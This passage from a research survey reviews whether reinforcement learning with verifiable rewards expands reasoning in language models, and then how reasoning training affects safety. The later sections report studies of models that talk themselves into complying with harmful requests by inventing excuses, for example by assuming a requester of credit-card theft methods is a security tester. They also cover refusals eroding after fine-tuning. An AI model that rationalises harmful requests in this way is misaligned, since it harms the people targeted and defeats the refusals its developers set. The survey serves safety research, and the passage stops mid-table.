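Yue and colleagues tested models with 7 to 32 billion weights on mathematics, code and questions about images. In all three areas, the trained models solved more problems when given few attempts, but the base models overtook them when given many. On the Minerva set of quantitative problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. In one of their own training runs, pass@1 on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

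Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's results, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. The pattern also held on code, where a program is very unlikely to pass every test by luck.

They also found that the base model gave the trained model's answers a fairly high probability, and concluded that the reasoning was already in the base model. This part of the evidence is thin because it covers only two competition problems, with 16 answers from each model. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) gives stronger support. A 4-billion-parameter base model wrote the solutions, but the software substituted the trained model's top token wherever the two models' top choices differed. These substitutions affected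 about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the accuracy gain. The combination also had a higher pass@256 than the trained model, so most of the gain did not require the loss of variety. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) likewise concludes that training changes the distribution of outputs but largely preserves the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors.

Yue and colleagues tried three simple remedies. Raising the number of rollouts per question from 8 to 32 improved pass@k slightly. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. Raising the trained model's temperature at test time until its entropy matched the base model's also helped only slightly. The base model still scored higher at large k, so low entropy can't be the whole explanation. The temperature test is weak evidence about wider sampling during training,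 because adding randomness to every token afterwards does not bring back an approach that training has made rare.

### The reply from prolonged training

The best-known reply, NVIDIA's ProRL (2025), argued that the pattern appears in areas where base models are already well trained, and that long training can expand reasoning elsewhere. It trained a distilled model with 1.5 billion weights, using looser upper clipping, dynamic sampling, a KL penalty and regular replacement of the reference model. The second version trained for 3,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, instruction following and logic puzzles.

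*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which four of ProRL's developers co-wrote, tested the released models with up to 16,384 attempts per question. Out of 3,404 questions, the second version solved 48 that the base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model solved. Thirty-nine of the 48 were outside mathematics, which partly supports ProRL's argument.

The results on puzzles varied widely by task. On one type of graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL's accuracy at the first attempt was 96%, compared with 12% for the base model, but both solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts. On a harder graph-colouring task and two other tasks, ProRL still led at the largest number of attempts. On puzzles about counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28% at the first attempt and the base model 4%, but after 1,024 attempts ProRL had solved 30% and the base model 40%.

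Chance affects which rare successes show up, but both models had the same number of attempts, so chance alone would not produce so many more losses than gains. Lucky guesses are harder to rule out when each model gets thousands of attempts per problem. With 8,192 attempts at each of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, the base model solved 93.3% and ProRL's first version solved 83.3%. But every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so uniform random guessing would almost certainly hit the right one in that many tries. A base model that gives a wider range of wrong answers will also make more lucky guesses.

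*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) tries to reconcile the two sides by proposing that training first narrows what a model can solve and later expands it. Wu and colleagues saw the opposite trend in a 300-step DAPO run, which was only a tenth as long as ProRL's. Between steps 30 and 300, the number of olympiad problems the model newly solved fell from 13 to 5, while the number it could no longer solve rose from 22 to 61.

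Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute the losses to continued training on questions the model can already solve. If a model solves a question once in eight attempts, and its true success rate is about 1/8, it is practically certain to solve it within 256 attempts. Further training on that question can't raise pass@256, but it still concentrates probability on the most common solution. In their run with a seven-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model, training from epoch 5 to epoch 20 raised pass@1 on two test sets from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

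Chen and colleagues then updated the model only on questions where all eight rollouts had failed. GRPO would get no signal from such groups because it compares each reward with the group average. With rewards of +1 and −1 and no such comparison, training can still make the failed answers less likely. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Ordinary training also enabled the model to solve some new problems, but it stopped solving a larger number, so a model can learn something new even when the total it solves falls. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces these losses to questions that the base model rarely solves, where many attempts are most useful.

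More rollouts per question can help with those rare successes. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) took ProRL's model, which had stopped improving, and continued training it with 512 rollouts per question instead of 16. Its mathematics scores rose again, while the model that continued training with 16 rollouts levelled off and then got worse. The extra rollouts let each update use more of the variety already in the model's answers, but they don't make the answers more varied.

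### Exploring over a training run or within a group

In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) rewarded variety directly. They compared all the answers a model gave during training with an equal number from the base model. The model being trained solved questions faster at first but eventually solved fewer in total. It also gave fewer different answers to questions it had never solved. Those questions provided no reward to learn from, so the narrowing had apparently spread from the questions it had solved.

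Their remedy is to count final answers. A mathematics question may have endless possible solutions, but even large samples from the base model contained fewer than 50 different final answers per question on average. With so few answers to count, two kinds of exploration are easy to reward.

**Historical exploration** covers the whole training run. The software records how often the model has given each answer to a question, N, and adds a bonus proportional to

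min(1, √(1/N))

Song and colleagues tested a bonus that shrinks as the model repeats an answer, from 1 the first time to 0.5 after four times and 0.1 after a hundred. This helped the model solve more training questions but did not consistently improve its test results. They suspect the bonus encouraged the model to keep returning to wrong answers. They got better results by subtracting a constant from it. With a constant of 0.5, for example, the bonus becomes a penalty once the model has given an answer more than four times.

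**Batch exploration** penalises repeated answers only within the current group. If four of eight rollouts answer 12, three answer 15 and one answers 18, the penalties per rollout are 3/8, 2/8 and 0.

A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. It could get a high historical bonus by giving eight copies of an answer it has rarely given before, or avoid the batch penalty by giving the same set of eight different wrong answers in every epoch. Historical exploration is therefore better suited to finding the right answer during training, which helps pass@1, while batch exploration is better suited to producing a final model whose answers vary, which helps pass@k.

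Song and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with three random seeds for each method, and tested them on four mathematics benchmarks with up to 32 attempts. Historical and batch exploration both beat GRPO on nearly every measure. Historical exploration with a constant had the best peak results in most settings, while batch exploration kept a higher pass@k for large k at the end of training. The two methods differed less in practice than the theory suggests, since each usually improved both kinds of performance.

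Batch exploration added variety on training questions the model had not yet solved. For these, a group of eight samples contained 5.4 different answers on average, compared with 4.8 with GRPO. For solved questions, the average was about 2.3 with both. These counts can't show whether the model uses more methods, because two different proofs of the same result count as a repetition. The batch penalty therefore gives the model no reason to keep both proofs.

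### Rewarding unusual reasoning

Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, compare whole solutions instead of final answers. As the model reads an answer, it computes a long list of internal numbers at each token. The average of these lists, h, represents the answer. The bonus for answer i in a group is

bonus = hᵢᵀ Σ⁻¹ hᵢ, where Σ = λI + Σⱼ hⱼhⱼᵀ

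The sum runs over all answers in the group, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The bonus is large if h points in a direction that few other answers share. For example, a group might have eight answers whose h vectors all have length 1, with seven vectors identical and the eighth perpendicular to them. Each of the seven answers then gets a bonus of about 0.14, and the eighth gets about 1.

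Training adds a multiple of this bonus to the reward for correctness. So even when all eight answers in a group are wrong, training still pushes the model towards the most unusual ones. DARLING instead multiplies quality by diversity, so wrong answers get no reward.

Tuyls and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the bonus and compared its pass@k with that of the untrained model and a model trained with GRPO. On GSM8K, the MATH problem set and AIME 2024, the GRPO model fell below the untrained model at large k, but the model trained with the bonus did not. On AIME 2024, the model trained with the bonus solved as many problems in 80 attempts as the GRPO model did in 256. The bonus modestly reduced pass@k at small k. An alternative that gives larger rewards to less likely answers did slightly better on AIME 2024 up to about 64 attempts.

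The base model also assigned much lower probabilities to the new answers than to GRPO's, which Tuyls and colleagues interpret as a move beyond sharpening. Odd wording would lower the probabilities too, so the pass@k results are better evidence. The method depends on the quality of the model's internal representations. When Tuyls and colleagues used the bonus to choose which sampled answers to check, without any training, it helped strong models but not a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and it sometimes made weak models' results worse. It did not help with answers sampled at a high temperature, probably because incoherent text also looks unusual.

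### Entropy does not predict performance

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* trained Qwen models with three and seven billion weights under six objectives and found that the objectives that preserved more entropy did not consistently produce better models, which suggests that variety alone does not improve reasoning. One objective, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training, yet the larger model still solved 71.0% of the problems in MATH500. DAPO did best on that test with 77.2%, but two other objectives beat it when the model had 64 attempts (94.8% and 94.0%, compared with 92.6%). Each run used only one random seed, so the small differences may not be repeatable.

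One reason is that entropy also falls when a model stops making mistakes or settles on one wording. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* measures the loss of solution strategies separately. It groups correct solutions with valid reasoning by main strategy and computes the effective number of strategies.

The paper uses the term "harmful collapse" only for a drop in this number that coincides with fewer problems solved over many attempts, or with worse results on unfamiliar kinds of problems. Every trained model that could be measured had lost some strategies. Models that kept more of them tended to solve more problems when given many attempts, but the paper describes this link as exploratory.

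Other experiments also separate useful variety from mere uncertainty:

- *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) found that two diversity methods raised entropy substantially without a matching gain in reasoning.
- In *GRPODropout* (2026), DAPO had relatively high entropy and varied reasoning in a four-billion-weight model but not the highest pass@32.
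- Hu and colleagues changed only which tokens an entropy bonus covered. The model scored 57.9 without a bonus, 53.2 with a bonus over the whole vocabulary and 58.1 with one limited to the likelier tokens. Their full method, which ties different answers to different seeds in the prompt, reached 62.1.
- *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) compared an entropy bonus with a bonus for novelty in small-scale runs. Both reached a pass@32 of 28.0% on hard olympiad problems, but the entropy run peaked at step 5 and then got worse, while the novelty run remained stable.

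Token entropy can rise even as a model's final answers become less varied. Wu and colleagues found that ProRL raised average token entropy from 0.44 to 0.52, while the entropy of its final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66. Accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4% over the same training. A model should settle on one final answer when that answer is correct.

### Evolution strategies compared with GRPO

Broad coverage does not require varied token sampling either. Evolution strategies make many slightly different copies of a model by adding random noise to its weights, score each copy's answers, and move the original weights towards those of the copies that scored well. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with GRPO on models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, using about the same amount of computation for each.

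GRPO, which produced a narrower distribution of outputs, improved pass@1 more than evolution strategies did, but evolution strategies had higher average pass@16 and pass@32. After training on school mathematics, GRPO scored below the base model on both pass@16 and pass@32 in 15 of 18 comparisons.

Ba and colleagues attribute the coverage to differences between the noisy models. If one model never solves a problem and another solves it half the time, one answer from each gives a 50% chance of success. Two answers from a single model that solves it 25% of the time, which is the average of those two rates, give a 44% chance. But only one model remains after training, and their proof that it keeps the benefit requires extra conditions on the update. Evolution strategies also replace GRPO's whole method of updating the weights, so this comparison cannot show that diversity caused the difference.

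### What else changed in these experiments?

Many of the studies that report expansion changed several things at once. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points across five starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. But in each of three rounds, they first fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to about 20 problems near the limit of its ability, then ran GRPO on questions selected for suitable difficulty. The model may therefore have learned the new methods from the teacher.

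| Study | Main change | What changed with it | Result at large k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Bonus based on final answers | Little else | Better than GRPO in most settings |
| Tuyls and colleagues | Bonus for unusual internal representations | Little else | Loss relative to the untrained model disappeared |
| Chen and colleagues | Updates only on unsolved questions | Effective training data | Above the base model on hard tests |
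| ProRL | Longer training | Tasks, clipping, KL penalty, reference resets | More questions lost than gained |
| Cai and colleagues | Curriculum of hard questions | Teacher's solutions, choice of data | Well above the starting models |
| Ba and colleagues | Noise in the weights | The whole optimiser | Better than GRPO |

The two exploration bonuses provide the best evidence that diversity itself helps, because the comparison runs used the same models, data and basic algorithm. But a bonus also reduces the influence of the correctness reward, and this can protect a model from overtraining. That protection probably explains part of the advantage of exploration in Song and colleagues' Llama runs, where GRPO was worse at step 700 than at step 100. It does not explain all of it, since exploration was already ahead on most measures at step 100. A run with random bonuses of the same size would separate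 the two effects.

When Xu and colleagues tested filtered rollouts from a smaller model, the benefit disappeared along with the extra diversity. This result and the earlier experiments make a reasonable case that more varied rollouts can improve mathematical reasoning. The case is stronger for success over many attempts than for the first answer, where the representation-based bonus slightly reduced accuracy.

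The checkpoint from which reinforcement learning starts can change the result even when the diversity method stays the same. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, reinforcement learning after SFT on the same questions mainly sharpened the model's output distribution, while reinforcement learning directly from the pre-training checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. The paper's hypothesis is that a model already trained on the solutions refines them instead of producing different ones. PrAg-PO scored higher with varied templates, but its format rewards changed along with the prompts, so the gain can't be attributed to prompt diversity alone.

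### Larger models and agents

Most of these experiments tested models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights on mathematics. The results for larger models are mixed. Yue and colleagues found the crossing curves at 32 billion weights. Two models with 14 billion weights in Wu and colleagues' tests also lost more questions than they gained, but the numbers were small (23 lost and 8 gained for one, 23 lost and 16 gained for the other). These models differ from ProRL in their training as well as their size. *LUMOS* (2026) compared RLVR with SFT at 7, 13 and 32 billion weights and found that RLVR's advantage narrowed at the largest size. The paper suggests that RLVR builds new ability in small models and mostly makes large ones more efficient, although a narrower lead over SFT does not by itself show this.

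There is better evidence that RL expands what a model can solve when the model acts as an agent. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) used RL to train a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts per question, the RL-trained agent solved 81 of 100 such questions, the base model solved 77, and a model trained by SFT on the same questions solved 73. The agent solved five questions that the base model missed and missed one that the base model solved, a difference that would occur fairly often by chance. The comparison with the SFT model is more convincing, since the agent gained nine questions and lost one. On mathematics problems without the tool, the agent and the base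 model each solved 84.

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that trained agents had a more consistent lead over their base models on four kinds of tasks, including code and database queries. The lead persisted as the number of attempts grew, provided each attempt allowed enough turns. With few turns, it shrank and sometimes reversed.

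The gain came mainly from recovering after mistakes. When both models started from the same point in a coding task, a trained four-billion-parameter model chose a better next step than the base model in only 46.8% of cases. This rose to 67.3% after Zhu and colleagues inserted an error. The base model gave the trained model's individual actions almost as high a probability as its own, but it was much less likely to produce the whole sequence.

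On long tasks, sharpening can thus lead to expansion. If a task requires 20 good decisions and a model makes each one with a probability of 70%, it has only about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts. At 90% per decision, it is almost certain to. This improvement requires only greater reliability, not new kinds of action, so these results are not evidence that the agents sampled more widely.

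Zhu and colleagues tested one form of variety by changing the turn limit during training. This improved success under both short and long limits, and made the quality of individual steps decline less. The change varied the agent's working conditions rather than the answers within a group.

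## Does training on mathematics and code weaken a model's refusals?

Training on mathematics and code can weaken a model's refusals, even when the data contain nothing harmful. Several models that learned to write out long reasoning through SFT went from refusing nearly all harmful requests to answering most of them. RLVR has usually weakened refusals much less, although the most direct evidence comes from models that either learned little or had weak refusals to begin with.

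### Harmful answers before and after training

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, compared eight fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with the models they started from. Six were trained with RLVR and two with SFT. Each model answered 1,418 requests from five test sets on hate speech, polarising topics, physical danger and other harms, and a classifier marked each answer as harmful or not. On average, the share of harmful answers fell by 3 percentage points after RLVR and rose by 25 points after SFT.

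The table breaks these averages down by model. The middle columns give the percentage of harmful answers on BeaverTails, which supplied 1,000 of the requests. The last column gives the change, in percentage points, across all requests.

| Starting model | Training | Before | After | Change, all five sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR, mathematics | 26.1 | 28.2 | +2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics | 62.6 | 52.6 | −8.8 |
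| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 62.6 | 38.0 | −20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, code | 14.3 | 14.9 | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 14.3 | 17.1 | +2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 9.9 | 15.7 | +4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.9 | 27.5 | +15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | 9.9 | 50.3 | +34.3 |

The RLVR average is negative only because of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which answered most harmful requests before the extra training and counts twice in the average. In the other four comparisons, harmful answers rose by an average of 2.4 points. Three of these rises are small enough to be chance. The 32-billion-parameter model's rise on BeaverTails, from 99 to 157 harmful answers in 1,000, is too large to be chance, but its results on the other four sets hardly changed.

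The largest fall came with the REINFORCE++ algorithm, but one of the paper's tables lists the model trained with it under Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct instead of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. If the table is right, harmful answers on BeaverTails rose from 14% to 38%. The table is probably wrong, because the trained model solved 66% of GSM8K problems, the same as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while the instruct model solved 91%.

Cho and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of −4.1 to −2.3 points for the RLVR average. The interval reflects chance in how the models answered these requests, not how much the result would vary with other models. Six models from one family are a small sample.

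Both models in the SFT average started from the same model, so the fairest comparison is with the RLVR model that also started from it. Its harmful answers rose by 4 points, compared with 15 and 34 for the SFT models. But its refusals may have changed less because it learned much less mathematics. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 13.3% to 16.7%, which is one more problem out of 30, while the SFT models reached 60.0% and 53.3%.

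Two of the RLVR models did improve substantially on MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B from 64.6% to 78.2% and Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 63.6% to 80.2%. Before training, these two had the highest rates of harmful answers, so they had fewer refusals to lose. No RLVR model both started with strong refusals and had a large reported gain in mathematics, which is the case that matters most to a developer.

### The safety drift bound

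Cho and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why RLVR might preserve safety. They assume that every answer follows one of a finite number of reasoning paths. Path r succeeds with probability g(r) and is safe with probability s(r). The earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of weight β then gives each path the weight w(r) = exp(g(r)/β), and the safety drift obeys

|change in average safety| ≤ |Cov(s, w)| / E[w]

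The covariance and the mean weight E[w] are both taken over the original model's paths. The proof in fact gives an equality at the optimum. If success and safety are statistically independent, the covariance is zero and average safety stays the same.

Suppose a model follows two paths equally often. Path A always succeeds and is safe 80% of the time, while path B never succeeds and is always safe.

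| Policy | Path A | Path B | Average safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50% | 50% | 0.90 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 73% | 27% | 0.85 |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 0.80 |

At β = 1, the weights are 2.72 and 1, so the mean weight is 1.86. The covariance is −0.086, and dividing it by 1.86 gives a drift of −0.046. At β = 0.1, path A's weight is about 22,000 times path B's, and average safety falls to path A's level. If both paths had been 90% safe, average safety would have stayed at 90% for any β.

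In this example, independence fully protects safety, but a weak penalty does little to protect it. Cho and colleagues set β to 0.0001 for their 7-billion-parameter model and 0.001 for their 32-billion-parameter model, far below the values in the table.

They add a worst-case bound on the drift for when independence fails, equal to the square root of the χ² divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of the paths have moved. In the example, the bound is 0.46 at β = 1, ten times the actual drift. At β = 0.1 the bound is 1, which is no limit because safety ranges from 0 to 1.

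Many training runs have no KL penalty, so they do not meet the theorem's first condition. DAPO and PrAg-PO omit the penalty, and *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) sets it to zero even in a run that rewards safe answers as well as correct mathematics. Without the penalty, a reward for correctness does not favor safe successful paths over unsafe ones.

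The theorem also treats each prompt separately, whereas a real model uses the same weights for every prompt. Cho and colleagues argue that independence holds if the reward is zero outside the target task. No answer to a request for help with burglary would then earn a reward, so the formula would leave the answers to it unchanged. But an update that improves the model's algebra can change the answer to the burglary request, because it changes the shared weights. A KL penalty calculated only on mathematics questions does not directly prevent this.

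The same reasoning would wrongly imply that SFT leaves refusals intact. Imitating solutions to mathematics problems does not require a model to change how it answers harmful requests, yet the SFT models did change. The bound is correct under its assumptions, but it omits the most plausible way that harmless training data weaken refusals.

### Models that reason their way into complying

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's refusals, for instance by presenting a harmful request as fiction. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, describe reasoning models that generate such excuses themselves. One model was asked for a strategy for stealing customers' credit card details from a shop. Its reasoning included the possibility that the user was a security professional testing the shop's defences, although the user had not said so.

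Yong and Bach tested nine models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, that had been trained on harmless reasoning tasks, mostly mathematics, science and code. They gave the models 313 plainly worded harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. The models gave harmful answers to 60–95% of the requests, compared with fewer than 5% before the reasoning training.

GPT-5 scored answers from 1 to 5, and any answer above 1 counted as harmful, even a mostly unhelpful one with a single useful detail. This low threshold is unlikely to explain most of the increase, because in the 102 cases that Yong and Bach examined most closely, about 90% of the answers from one model, s1.1-7B, outlined how to carry out the request.

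The models could still recognise the requests as harmful, labelling 95–99% of them unsafe when asked to classify them. In over 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the written reasoning also correctly described the request as harmful or illegal before giving a reason to help.

Yong and Bach argue that reasoning training makes the model more compliant in general, and that the excuses then lead it to treat a request as less harmful. To test this, they found two directions in the model's internal activations, one that separates complying from refusing and one that separates requests it treats as harmful from those it treats as harmless. Before s1.1-7B wrote any reasoning, its activations already pointed towards compliance, while those of the model it was trained from pointed strongly away from it.

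They then returned to the point just before each excuse and resampled the sentence until it contained no excuse. The original sentences raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered the perceived-harm score by 2.9. The replacements changed these scores by only −0.2 and +0.1. Pushing the activations back towards perceived harm after an excuse also made the model refuse more often.

This is good evidence that the excuses affect the model's internal state, but they explain only some of the harmful answers. Self-jailbreaking appeared in 20–60% of those answers, depending on the model. Excuses also did not always lead to harmful answers. After Yong and Bach repaired s1.1-7B by training it on safety data, about 37% of its safe answers still contained an excuse in the reasoning. The general shift towards compliance may therefore matter more than the excuses.

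Adding a small amount of safety data to reasoning training can sharply reduce harmful answers. Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B from its starting model on the original 1,000 reasoning examples plus 50 in which the reasoning considers a safety policy and then refuses. Harmful answers on StrongREJECT fell from 80.2% to 4.9%, with no loss of reasoning ability. On WildJailbreak, which uses deliberate jailbreaks, they fell from 90.7% to 19.7%. Fifty safety examples also reduced a Llama model's harmful answers on StrongREJECT from 81.7% to 8.1%. *GR-SAP* (2026) similarly preserved safety during SFT on mathematics by making safety data 10% of the mix, usually with less than one point of accuracy lost.

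Adding safety data afterwards can reduce reasoning accuracy much more. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applied safety SFT to the finished s1.1-7B. The model's refusals improved, but its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 81.4% to 10.2% with a dataset of direct refusals and to 20.0% with another. The safety examples were also different, so timing may not be the only reason for the contrast. Safety data refined to stay closer to the model's own distribution preserved far more of its reasoning.

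### SFT or reinforcement learning?

Yong and Bach's results look like the opposite of Cho and colleagues' finding for RLVR, but most of their models learned to reason through SFT:

| Training on reasoning | Models |
|---|---|
| SFT only | Three s1 models, two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 |
| SFT and reinforcement learning | Phi-4-mini-reasoning, Nemotron |
| Reinforcement learning only | UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL |
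| Unknown | rStar-Coder-Qwen3-0.6B |

The paper's main text classifies Nemotron, the model from the ProRL project, as trained only by reinforcement learning. But according to a footnote, Nemotron started from a distilled model, so supervised fine-tuning may already have weakened its refusals.

The two papers have similar results for SFT. Both report a large increase in harmful answers from the 32-billion-weight s1 model, and Cho and colleagues measured an increase of 40 points on BeaverTails. Much of the apparent conflict between the papers therefore disappears when SFT and reinforcement learning are considered separately.

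UniReason is the exception. Its developers trained it on 47,000 mathematics problems with reinforcement learning alone, yet in Yong and Bach's tests it falls within the published range of 60–95% harmful answers. In one of their examples, it uses an innocent purpose as an excuse to comply. Cho and colleagues, by contrast, never saw harmfulness rise by more than 4 points over all their requests after RLVR. UniReason had a different starting model, and Yong and Bach used different requests and a lower threshold, so comparing the two results cannot isolate the cause of the difference. UniReason still shows that avoiding SFT does not guarantee safety.

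The damage from SFT varies between models as well:

- *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) found that training on logic and commonsense reasoning generally increased harmful behaviour, but one small model, OLMo2-1B, gave 4–5 points fewer harmful answers on one benchmark.
- Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, likewise report that the effect does not always appear across architectures, sizes and datasets.
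- In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), imitating reasoning made Qwen3-8B more resistant to attacks that add a suffix to the prompt. The same kind of training raised the attacks' success rate on a 70-billion-weight Llama model from 7.9% to 58.6%.
- *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) saw safety fall more sharply in Mistral models than in Qwen models during SFT on GSM8K.

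Cho and colleagues tested only Qwen models, so their results may not carry over to other families.

### Does learning from its own samples protect a model?

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to an independent check, because it compares both methods on the same models and tasks. In one task, Countdown, the model combines given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. For SFT, a larger Llama model wrote the solutions, and the researchers kept only the correct ones. The table shows the change in accuracy on Countdown and the average loss on five other tests, in percentage points. A negative loss is a small improvement.

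| Starting model | Method | Gain on Countdown | Loss on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | SFT | 25.5 | 36.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | GRPO | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | SFT | 10.4 | 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | GRPO | 29.2 | −0.3 |

With GRPO, the model learned more and its average score on the five other tests barely fell. This counters the objection that RLVR preserves safety only when the model learns little. However, only two of those five tests measure safety, and a rise in another score could offset a fall in refusals in the average.

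Chen and colleagues attribute the preservation of old abilities to on-policy data, meaning answers sampled from the current model. Removing the KL penalty left gains and losses about the same, except in Llama models trained to follow instructions. A simpler algorithm without GRPO's advantage estimates also preserved old abilities. SFT on the starting model's own correct answers still caused heavy losses, but sampling new answers at the start of each pass through the data largely prevented them.

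This explanation fits RLVR better than the safety drift bound does because it doesn't depend on a KL penalty. Training on a model's own samples tends to keep the model close to its starting point, whereas imitating another model's solutions can require larger changes, some of which may affect refusals.

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, dispute that on-policy data are necessary. They revisited the case in which Chen and colleagues had seen SFT do the most damage, a Llama model trained on general-knowledge questions. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, SFT matched GRPO's gain with essentially no loss of old abilities. On a tool-use task, gentler settings reduced the gain in the new skill by 1 point but preserved 9 points more of the old abilities. The tests of old abilities included two safety tests, which were among those with the largest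 drops under aggressive settings.

Chen and colleagues had tried a lower learning rate in SFT on a model's own answers, but the model learned too little, even with more passes through the data. Joshi and colleagues used smaller batches, which allow more updates per pass and may explain the difference.

Even with good settings, the problem remained on bar exam questions, where the best compromise for SFT lowered scores on old abilities by 9.9 points. An on-policy alternative, in which the model learns from a copy of itself that can see the example answer, lowered them by 5.4. Joshi and colleagues did not train on long mathematical solutions like those behind s1.1, so it is unclear whether gentler settings would have preserved that model's refusals.

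*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that repeatedly training a model on harmless data it generated itself can also gradually weaken its safety behaviour. On current evidence, RLVR is a safer default than SFT, but some of SFT's poor record comes from how developers have run it.

### Narrow refusals and wider sampling

Refusals may be especially easy to lose because they vary so little. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, collected answers to 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to the harmful requests began with the words "I cannot provide information", while the most common opening for the harmless requests began only about 1% of answers. In a separate experiment, a model took roughly 100 training steps to learn a fixed refusal, about as many as it took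 to learn an unrelated fixed sentence. Zhang and colleagues argue that such a stock response has little connection to the meaning of the request, so later training can easily overwrite it.

They then trained models to explain what was wrong with each request instead of giving a stock refusal. After further SFT, these models gave fewer harmful answers than models with stock refusals in all three set-ups. With Mistral, for example, the harmful-answer rate was 70% for the model trained on explanations and 87% for the one trained on stock refusals. But these rates had started at 11% and 24%, so both rose by about 60 points. The gap in a Qwen set-up did not widen during further training either. The explanations clearly made the models safer at first, but the evidence that they made safety last longer is mixed.

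These experiments used SFT, and neither Cho and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues tested whether more varied rollouts change the result for RLVR. Cho and colleagues trained their own models with a single prompt template, which asked for step-by-step reasoning, and used the same template in the safety tests. Removing that request from the test prompt changed the harmfulness scores of their 32-billion-parameter model, but raising the sampling temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 did not increase them. They made both changes at test time, not during training.

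A simulation by Chen and colleagues suggests that variety could affect how much old knowledge a model loses in training. It represents a policy as one or two bell curves and compares simplified versions of SFT and reinforcement learning. With separate curves for old knowledge and the new task, reinforcement learning left the old curve largely intact, while SFT lost 0.12 of its overlap with that curve. With only one curve, reinforcement learning lost slightly more than SFT, 0.70 against 0.64. Even with two curves, reinforcement learning began to damage old knowledge when the new task lay far from anything the policy already did. Bell curves are a crude stand-in for a language model, but methods that push a model towards unfamiliar answers could lose some of the protection that ordinary RLVR seems to offer.

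## When does wider sampling make a model less safe, and when safer?

Wider sampling makes a model less safe if the reward favours the unsafe answers it produces, and safer if the reward penalises them. Too little variety can also hinder safety training, because GRPO has no safe answer to reinforce if every sampled answer to a harmful request is unsafe. No published study appears to have varied the system prompts in reasoning training and then measured how often the model refuses harmful requests.

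### The erosion argument

The argument that diverse sampling erodes safety has four steps:

1. A safety-trained model still gives unsafe answers a small probability.
2. Wider sampling draws these answers more often.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the answers it draws more likely.
4. The model therefore becomes less safe.

There is good evidence for the first step. Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026), in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, argue that safety training usually suppresses unsafe answers without eliminating them. If a model answers a request unsafely with probability ρ, the chance of at least one unsafe answer among N independent samples is

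1 − (1 − ρ)^N

| Probability of an unsafe answer | 8 samples | 64 samples | 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
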